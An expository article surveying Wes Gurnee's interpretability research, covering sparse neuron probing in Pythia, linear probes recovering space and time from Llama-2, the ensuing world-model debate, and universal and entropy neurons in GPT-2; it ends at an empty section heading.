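# Wes Gurnee on sparse probing, world representations and the limits of sparse autoencoders

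## Gurnee's background and the search for meaningful neurons, 2023

Wes Gurnee is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. He works on interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output, and his papers since 2023 investigate the form in which language models store knowledge. He came from operations research, the mathematics of optimisation, and the bibliography dblp lists a 2022 paper of his on gerrymandering. In the winter of 2022–23 he joined the third cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and worked under Neel Nanda. He then finished a doctorate at MIT, where his adviser was the optimisation specialist Dimitris Bertsimas and he also worked with the physicist Max Tegmark. He submitted his thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (Gurnee, 2025), on 28 January 2025, according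 to its record. According to his MATS profile, he joined Anthropic after graduate school, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) lists him there on 27 March 2025, so he probably joined early that year.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (feed-forward) layers process each token separately.

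A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function that flattens most negative values to nearly zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation at that token, and when it is large the neuron "fires". The layer then multiplies each activation by a fixed output vector belonging to that neuron. Leaving out a constant, the arithmetic for a layer with d neurons is:

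new residual stream = old residual stream + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d w_d

Here a₁ is the activation of neuron 1 and w₁ is its output vector. A researcher can study a neuron by asking what input makes its activation large, or what its output vector does after the layer adds it. In 2023 Gurnee mostly took the first approach, but much of the 2026 argument over that work depends on what the output vectors do.

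Gurnee and his co-authors used "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is French". Neurons would be simplest to interpret if each feature had its own. A neuron that fires for exactly one feature is monosemantic, and one that fires for several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

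The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model with more features than dimensions can still represent each feature as its own direction, made from a combination of neurons, if those directions are allowed to be slightly non-orthogonal. This causes interference, where activity from one feature also registers faintly as another. Superposition forces neurons to be polysemantic, but they can be polysemantic without it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features that are exactly orthogonal to one another but not aligned with the neurons.

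Most of the field responded to superposition with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few dictionary entries. The entries have no labels, so a person or another model has to work out what each one means. Gurnee's first interpretability paper, from May 2023, instead starts with a labelled feature and searches for the neurons that represent it.

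### Choosing k neurons out of thousands

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of the input from a model's activations. An ordinary probe may use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows that the information is present but gives little idea where. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited the probe to at most k neurons and varied k. If a probe with k = 1 performs well, the feature has something close to its own neuron. If only probes with larger k perform well, the feature is spread across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP activations because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons could plausibly represent features. The residual stream has no such preferred axes.

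Selecting the neurons is the hard part. The largest model in the study has 16,384 neurons in each MLP layer, which allows about 730 billion sets of three and roughly ten quintillion sets of five. Scoring neurons one at a time and taking the top few can miss the best set, because two high-scoring neurons that carry the same information are little more useful than one. In general the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for every case.

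Gurnee and his co-authors began with a quick filter, comparing each neuron's mean activation on examples with and without the feature and keeping the neurons with the largest gap. For larger k, they then used adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest coefficients, retrains on those, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. In the main experiments, this went from 256 neurons down to one. For small k, they used a cutting-plane algorithm that Bertsimas and co-workers had developed for sparse classification. It keeps an optimistic bound on how well each subset of neurons could do, fits a probe to the most promising subset, uses the result to tighten the bound, and stops when no remaining subset could beat the best one found.

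That last method proves that the chosen set of neurons is optimal, but only among those that survived the filter. This addresses an old complaint about neuron-level probing, that a low score could result from a bad choice of neurons as easily as from a missing feature. A probe with very few inputs also has little capacity to memorise its training data.

The labelled data matter as much as the search. Finding a "politician" feature requires negative examples that rule out related features. If the negatives are only other people's names, the probe may pick out a neuron for political content in general, and if they are random tokens, it may pick out a neuron for people.

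Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes by precision (the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct), recall (the share of true cases that it catches) and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Comparing precision with recall is often more informative than F1 alone. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron is polysemantic or covers something broader than the label, while high precision with low recall suggests that it covers something narrower. Some neurons did not match standard grammatical categories. One found in the search for passive verbs fired on all of them and also on neighbouring prepositions, and one found in the search for verbs fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

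### Social security and the French neuron

The study covered more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections, including natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. It used seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI.

The evidence for superposition came from compound words. The model receives "social security" as two tokens, and neither has the meaning of the phrase on its own, so an early layer has to recognise the pair. Gurnee and his co-authors took 21 such phrases and looked for neurons that fired on the phrase but not on either word in other contexts. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly on the probing data, but on ordinary text the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

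For "social security", Gurnee and his coauthors identified three neurons in one layer. Each fired on the phrase and rarely on pairs that shared only one of its words. But each also fired on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly, so no single neuron reliably indicated the phrase. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

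In an invented example, three neurons each fire at strength 1 on a hundred phrases. All three fire on "social security", but at most one fires on any other phrase, so their total is 3 on "social security" and 1 or 0 on anything else. This works because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two phrases never add to the total at the same time. Combining neurons this way lets a layer recognise far more phrases than it has neurons.

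The authors believed this to be the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. They estimated how widespread it is indirectly, from the neurons' weights and biases. In an idealised model of phrase detection, neurons in superposition need large input weights and strongly negative biases, and this combination was most pronounced in the early layers of all seven Pythia models. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. This evidence is weaker than the direct observation of the three-neuron sum, because the weights and biases could have other causes.

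In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent the context of a whole passage, such as French text, code in the language Go, or documents from the US Patent Office. The word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go. They had guessed that context features would have their own neurons, because context affects nearly every prediction and because several contexts can apply at once, which would keep them from sharing neurons the way phrases do.

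Gurnee and his coauthors tested whether the French neuron mattered by ablating it, which means fixing its activation at zero throughout, and measuring the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, loss on French text rose by an average of 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, ablating one neuron raised it by 0.2%. Loss in other contexts hardly changed. The small model clearly relies on its neuron for a good share of its ability to predict French. The large model must get nearly all of that ability from elsewhere, so its neuron is better described as a good indicator of French than as the place where French is stored.

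Model size had no uniform effect on the probes either. Features for programming languages and facts about people became sparser in larger models, meaning that fewer neurons were enough to detect them. Parts of speech and compound words barely changed, and some of the simplest features of the plain text were sparsest in the smallest models. Gurnee and his co-authors proposed two opposing processes. Larger models learn rarer features, some of which gain a dedicated neuron. They also split coarse features into finer ones. For example, a neuron for words in capitals might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet, so that no single neuron matches the old label.

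### What the authors doubted, and what they hoped for

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that a probe finds correlations between activations and labels but by itself offers limited insight into causes, so they added ablations. They also noted that a probe can overlook an important neuron if another neuron duplicates its information.

Telling superposition from composition is harder. Suppose one neuron predicts "living female soccer player" badly and three neurons predict it well. That could be superposition, or the model could have separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", each with one clear meaning. The "social security" case is stronger evidence of superposition because the authors checked what else the three neurons responded to.

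Gurnee and his co-authors thought it extremely difficult to prove that any neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. It is unclear whether these neurons are impure or the human labels are slightly off. A rare second meaning could also go unnoticed in billions of tokens. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings.

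They were nonetheless optimistic, and hoped to add to the sense that "ambitious interpretability *is* possible". They wanted the field to rely more on observation, as biology and neuroscience do, and less on machine learning's usual experimental loop. They expected their basic insights to apply to frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4, but acknowledged that they had studied only the Pythia family, whose models were much smaller. Because superposition seemed to help models succeed, they doubted that anyone could design a competitive model without it. Instead, they proposed building a large library of labelled datasets for features relevant to safety and fairness, to examine new models and evaluate unsupervised methods such as SAEs.

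This is the closest thing to Gurnee's own view in 2023. According to the paper's statement of contributions, he proposed and led the research, did most of it and wrote the text, although Nanda shaped the main narrative and revised it substantially.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Over the next three years much of the field moved to SAEs and other learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite Gurnee's paper among the reasons, as evidence that neurons fire on many unrelated inputs. But the paper's context neurons were evidence to the contrary. By November 2026, when Shone and Dunlap were writing at Anthropic, researchers had returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had shown that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and had used them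 to trace circuits, the chains of components that produce a given output.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, a method that identifies directions by the words they make a model more likely to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the evangelist John. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases.

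The 1% figure measures something different from the 2023 observation, so it does not overturn it. It does weaken an inference many people drew from that observation, that a neuron with many unrelated triggers has no intelligible function. It is less clear whether the figure is also evidence against superposition in the early layers. If a neuron helps to signal "social security" along with a hundred unrelated phrases, it uses the same output vector for all of them, and one would expect that output to look mixed as well. But the J-lens describes a direction by words the model might output, and there may be no such word for an early neuron that marks two tokens as a unit.

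Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on the kind of safety task envisioned in the 2023 paper. The neurons they selected without any training generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

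Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputes the diagnosis itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that what looked like arbitrary packing is mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new jobs from its first one during training. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. His most detailed case against superposition comes from InceptionV1, an image model, where ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100%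 of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret without changing the model's size or training data.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers on each pass, loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that far outweighed the others. Short written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

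In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) challenged the sparsity result by counting how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token with the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Following a single prediction in the largest model therefore means accounting for about twenty times as many neurons, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

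None of this re-examines the neurons from 2023. Goodfire studied a far larger and newer model, with a different type of neuron, and gave most weight to strong activations. That weighting can change whether a neuron appears to have a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues described a neuron in an early layer of the smallest Pythia model that fires on "prime factors" and many other phrases. Over ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on one fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". It therefore looks nearly specialized if only its strongest activations are counted, even though it fires on many unrelated phrases. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that researchers use several tests for a single meaning, such as coherent inputs or a single causal role, and that a neuron can pass one and fail another.

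Researchers disagree about the cause of the jumble. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not among the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. The "social security" trio appears to be a counterexample, and neither Linsefors's general argument nor evidence from an image model refutes it. But this evidence comes from a few early neurons in small models, so it cannot show how common the arrangement is in current systems. Both explanations could be tested on those same neurons, because EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models throughout training. If Cammarata is right, the "prime factors" neuron should have spread from one trigger to its neighbours, but if it took on unrelated phrases from the start, superposition remains the better account.

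## A map of the world inside Llama-2, and the dispute over world models

The sparse probing paper dealt with yes-or-no features. Five months later, in October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark studied continuous quantities in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They asked whether a model trained only on text represents where places are and when things happened, and they tried to extract a literal map from it.

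### Reading coordinates from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names. Three contain places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three contain historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. They dropped places from the world dataset if their Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a model may have learned nothing about them.

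They ran every name through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they saved the residual stream at the last token of the name, by which point the model has processed all of it. This gives a matrix A with one row per name and one column per dimension of the residual stream (8,192 in the largest model). A second matrix, Y, holds the true coordinates or dates. The probe is a set of weights W that brings AW as close as possible to Y, and Gurnee and Tegmark fitted it by ridge regression:

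Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorise its training data. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Multiplying a new place's activations by Ŵ gives its predicted location.

The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model on names not used to train the probe. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 hidden neurons. The last two columns come from a test described below.

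| Dataset | Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error, group in training data | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
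| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probe gained at most 0.015 and did worse on three of the six datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model where a place is before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy considerably.

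### Country labels or coordinates

An R² of 0.911 does not show that the model contains a map, and Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main alternative themselves. Suppose the model has one direction for "is in France", another for "is in Peru" and so on, but nothing about where France and Peru are. The probe can give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude:

latitude ≈ 46 × (in France) − 10 × (in Peru) + …

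Every place then appears at the centre of its country. The result looks like a map, but its geometry comes from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reanalysed two of the six datasets and calculated that such a probe would get an R² of 0.96 if it placed everything at the average position of its true country. Llama-2's own score is lower, so it cannot rule this explanation out.

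Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes on data that left out one country, then tested them on that country. A probe that relied on country labels would have no weight for the missing country. For each place, they measured the share of all predictions that fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On average, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is much worse but still far from chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark inferred that the model represents relative positions, while the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

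They called this weak evidence because the model's labels need not follow national borders. If the model had labels such as "French-speaking" or "Andean", a probe could use them to place a country it wasn't trained on near its neighbours, even if the model contained no coordinates.

Larger gaps in a probe's training data reduce its accuracy more. Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, and R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a harsh test, since a probe trained without any places in the Americas must extrapolate to longitudes outside its training range. For dates, leaving out a single century had barely mattered, probably because the training data still included the centuries on either side. When Barenholtz left out one of five much longer periods at a time, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19.

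The evidence for a map is better at a finer scale. Barenholtz's world probe ordered places within a country poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But after he removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.53. So Llama-2 has some information about where a place lies inside its country. The American dataset also suggests this, because the 7-billion-parameter model reached an R² of 0.799 on places that are all in one country. But labels for states could account for a good deal of that result.

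Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the model stores places on a "discretized hierarchical mesh", a set of reference points at several scales, and represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points at each scale. Rouen, for example, might be close to the point for France at the coarsest scale, close to Normandy at the next, and part of the way from Paris to the coast at the finest. Country labels would then be only one level of a structure that also encodes position. Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to have more points and finer scales. In the New York results, R² rose from 0.219 in the smallest model to 0.359 in the largest, which fits that expectation but does not test whether the mesh exists. They suggested using sparse autoencoders to look for the reference points.

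### Space and time neurons

To find out whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found individual neurons whose weights alone predict location or date fairly well, for both cities and natural landmarks.

The neurons answer the country-label objection better than the probes do. In a probe, the researchers supply the coordinates that put the countries in order. If a neuron adds up country labels in order of longitude, the model's own training produced that order. But the search picked the best matches from a very large number of neurons, and some will resemble the probe by chance. Gurnee and Tegmark called the neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses these features, which overstates a result that is still a correlation.

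For the final version of the paper, the researchers added interventions on the 7-billion-parameter model. They set one time neuron, number 3610 in layer 19, to a series of values and had the model predict the decade in which a famous song, film and book came out. They ran nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing the time neuron's value changed the predicted decade, though the test covered only three works.

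They also set space and time neurons to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's loss rose most. For one space neuron, many of these passages had "Europe" as the next word. In one, a sentence about Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes, the loss rose by 1.97. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, the model gave "Europe" about a seventh of its previous probability. Another space neuron mattered most for the codes of tropical climate types, and one time neuron for the titles of albums from the early 1990s. Because Gurnee and Tegmark listed only the ten passages with the largest loss increases for each neuron, the lists indicate what a neuron contributes to, but not how much the model relies on it overall.

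### Literal maps and usable models

Gurnee announced the paper on X on 4 October 2023, writing of "finding a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2". The blog entry *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces his post. Tegmark wrote that Llama-2 contains "a detailed model of the world, quite literally", and that language models "aren't mere stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for systems that only recombine patterns in text. The abstract of the first version also included the phrase "literal world models". For the 2024 ICLR conference, Gurnee and Tegmark replaced it with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". They made a much narrower claim in the published paper, describing their findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

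The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, responding to the first version, had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". His co-author Ernest Davis noted that the paper's map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis proposed asking the model for the distance from one of those cities to a correctly placed one. He reasoned that if the answer did not follow from the mistaken position, the model was not using the map, and he bet heavily that it would not follow.

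Gurnee and Tegmark's preliminary experiments give Davis some support. The models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they reasoned in several steps, which made it harder to test whether the map affects the answers. But Davis's test has a flaw, because the cities in the Atlantic are the probe's predictions and the error may lie in the probe rather than the model.

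Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees that doesn't wrap around. This follows from what the researchers trained the probe to predict. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained a linear probe to predict positions in three dimensions from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probe recovered a globe, with an average error of 535 miles measured straight through the Earth, after he had removed about 7,000 landmarks that the model could not assign to the right country. If linear probes can recover both a flat map and a globe, their success does not show which of the two the model uses, if either.

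Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. Gurnee and Tegmark defined it as a compact, coherent and interpretable model of the process that generated the training data, and they tested for readable coordinates, which are one part of that. Marcus and Davis meant a structured representation that a system can use for navigation, robotics or answering new questions. Llama-2 could easily have readable coordinates without having a model it can use in these ways.

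In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) sets a condition that bears on both positions. He argues that a match between activations and geography is easy to find, and amounts to representation only if the system uses the match and that use explains its success at some task. He adds that activations might match geography only because they match some pattern in language that matches geography.

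### The map in the word statistics

Researchers had found such a pattern long before Llama-2. Marcus pointed to work from 2009 and 2017, and Barenholtz lists several examples. In one of them, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrence. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found that Word2Vec often predicted city coordinates with less error than the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Word2Vec gives each word one fixed vector, called a static embedding, which it learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. Gurnee and Tegmark cited this work and replied that they had studied models about a hundred times larger with ten times as much labelled data, but they did not test static embeddings on their own datasets.

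Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and used the same kind of probe. This gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for places and 0.42–0.57 for years of death, against 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B in his reproduction. Part of the gap arises because two places with the same name get the same average vector. When he used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, R² rose to 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death, which matched Llama-2-7B on the dates. Llama-2 was still much more accurate on places, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448.

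The article vectors have an advantage over Llama-2 because each is already matched to the right entity, and they come from Wikipedia, the source of much of the data. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed word associations can support this level of decoding, and does not claim that Llama-2 lacks a world model. His result does refute the argument that a high R² alone is evidence of something beyond word statistics. Static vectors explain less of the finer map within countries, where the correlations fell only from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what those vectors could predict. He did not test the 70-billion-parameter model, and his method cannot address the pinned neuron.

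Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics would contain a map at all. They assume that how often two place names occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the places:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Here P(i) is the frequency of one name, P(i, j) is how often both names appear in the same stretch of text, and C is some function of distance. Word embedding methods in effect learn the main components of a table of these co-occurrences. If the table depends only on distance, those components are waves across the map, and the waves that vary most slowly are the largest. One might rise gradually from the west coast of the United States to the east. A linear probe can rebuild latitude or longitude by adding these waves together, much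 as a Fourier series rebuilds a straight line from sines. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map.

For the 48 contiguous American states, the predicted waves agreed well with those in word embeddings and in a language model. The structure is also hard to remove. After Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two month names from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle, because words like "ski" still linked December with other winter months. Their proofs cover only word embeddings, and the evidence for language models is that the geometry looks the same.

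This supports Marcus's point that geography is already in the text, but it also weakens the contrast both sides relied on between statistics and a map. If nearby places occur together more often, a model that compresses those statistics will represent relative positions, not only country labels. The waves do not rule out the mesh, since evenly spaced reference points that overlap with their neighbours would also produce waves as their main components.

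### From a readable map to a used one

The remaining disagreement is about whether models use these representations. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, answered the critics within months by altering spatial representations in two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The changes affected both next-word prediction and a task that depends on geography. Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied the layout of objects in a described scene. Pushing activations along the direction for "above" or "below" produced the intended answer in all 100 trials, but doing the same for "behind" worked in only 5.

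Such failures may be common. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that linear probes often pick out directions with little effect on a model's output. When probes were limited to directions that do affect it, their median power to steer the model rose by 17–118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The direction that best predicts latitude in Llama-2 could therefore be one the model doesn't use.

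Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for world models without probing activations. They define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. A network that has learned the world model should generalise from a few examples in ways that depend on the state. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Then they fine-tuned it on a small share of the gravitational forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of the test, they fitted formulas to its force predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's.

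They found something similar with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on game records was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer to different move sequences that lead to the same board. It tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. These results weaken the general inference from accurate prediction to a world model, but they don't count directly against Llama-2's map, because these models learned orbits and games rather than geography.

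Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a model lacks an accurate map when it has one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best one almost always chose legal turns, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was incoherent and included physically impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that model and found an accurate map. They could read off the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they replaced the direction for the current intersection with the direction for another, the model made the right next move for the new location in 93% of 200 test scenes, against 8% with randomly chosen intersections.

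Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to superposition, which sometimes makes the model lose track of its location even though its map is good. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the residual stream, and on long, unfamiliar rides the signal for the true location weakens until the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Strengthening the true signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

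As with Llama-2, a linear probe could read coordinates from Beckmann and colleagues' taxi model. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections held out of its training with an R² of 0.988. But they do not claim that the model uses those coordinates. Their evidence that the model uses its internal representations comes from the swapped intersections and from a separate "goal compass", a circular representation of the direction to the destination. When they fixed the compass to north or south, the taxi drove in that direction.

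## Neurons, directions and the errors of sparse autoencoders, 2024

Gurnee's 2023 searches each began with a label, such as French text or latitude, so they could only find neurons for features that somebody had thought to label. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for meaningful neurons without using labels. They reasoned that a neuron is more likely to be interpretable if a similar neuron appears when the model is trained again from scratch.

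### Neurons that recur across training runs

The researchers compared five versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each one. For every neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most closely. The best match among so many candidates will look fairly good by chance, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result:

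excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

They called a neuron universal if this number exceeded 0.5, though they acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in a Pythia model but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%.

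Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Each neuron in the largest family fires on one particular word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical features such as negation, or topics such as places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that fires on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it.

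Gurnee and his co-authors also examined how neurons affect the output. From about halfway through the model, more and more neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become much more common. These suppressing neurons fire more often when the next token belongs to their set, so they may be correcting overconfident guesses. Some other neurons effectively switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token, from which it copies almost nothing.

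Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. That inference depends on a strict test, in which each neuron has to match a single neuron in another model. Two models could divide the same features among their neurons differently, and both sets of neurons could still be intelligible, as the researchers who returned to neurons in 2026 would expect. The universal neurons do seem to matter, however, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a follow-up from 2025, reports that ablating them significantly raises the model's loss. It also reports that they appear early in training and that over 80% remain universal at later stages.

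### Neurons that regulate confidence

One neuron in GPT-2 medium had very large weights but less direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens than any other neuron in the model. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Gurnee and his co-authors suspected that it works through the final normalisation layer. There, GPT-2 centres the residual stream x, divides it by its standard deviation, and multiplies the result by a matrix W to give each token a score:

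scores = W × (x − mean of x) ÷ (standard deviation of x)

Suppose a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that W maps almost to zero. The vector has little direct effect on any token's score, but it increases the standard deviation, so every score shrinks. If one token scores 4 and another 2, the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. If the standard deviation doubles, the scores become 2 and 1, and the ratio falls to e ≈ 2.7. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident and its distribution has higher entropy, which is why these are called entropy neurons.

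Gurnee and his co-authors produced this effect by fixing the neuron's activation at high values, but noted that this did not prove the model uses the neuron that way. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues investigated further in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), with Gurnee advising on the experiments and the write-up. They set six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small to their average activation, first letting the standard deviation change and then holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the neurons' effect, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding matrix W nearly erases. The team found similar neurons in four other model families, including Llama-2.

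When a passage repeats, GPT-2 becomes very confident about what comes next. Stolfo and colleagues found that preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average during the repeat cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been holding that confidence down. On ordinary text, it slightly worsens correct predictions and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. A researcher who looked only at the words the neuron promotes would miss nearly all of its effect.

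### Features that need one direction, or more

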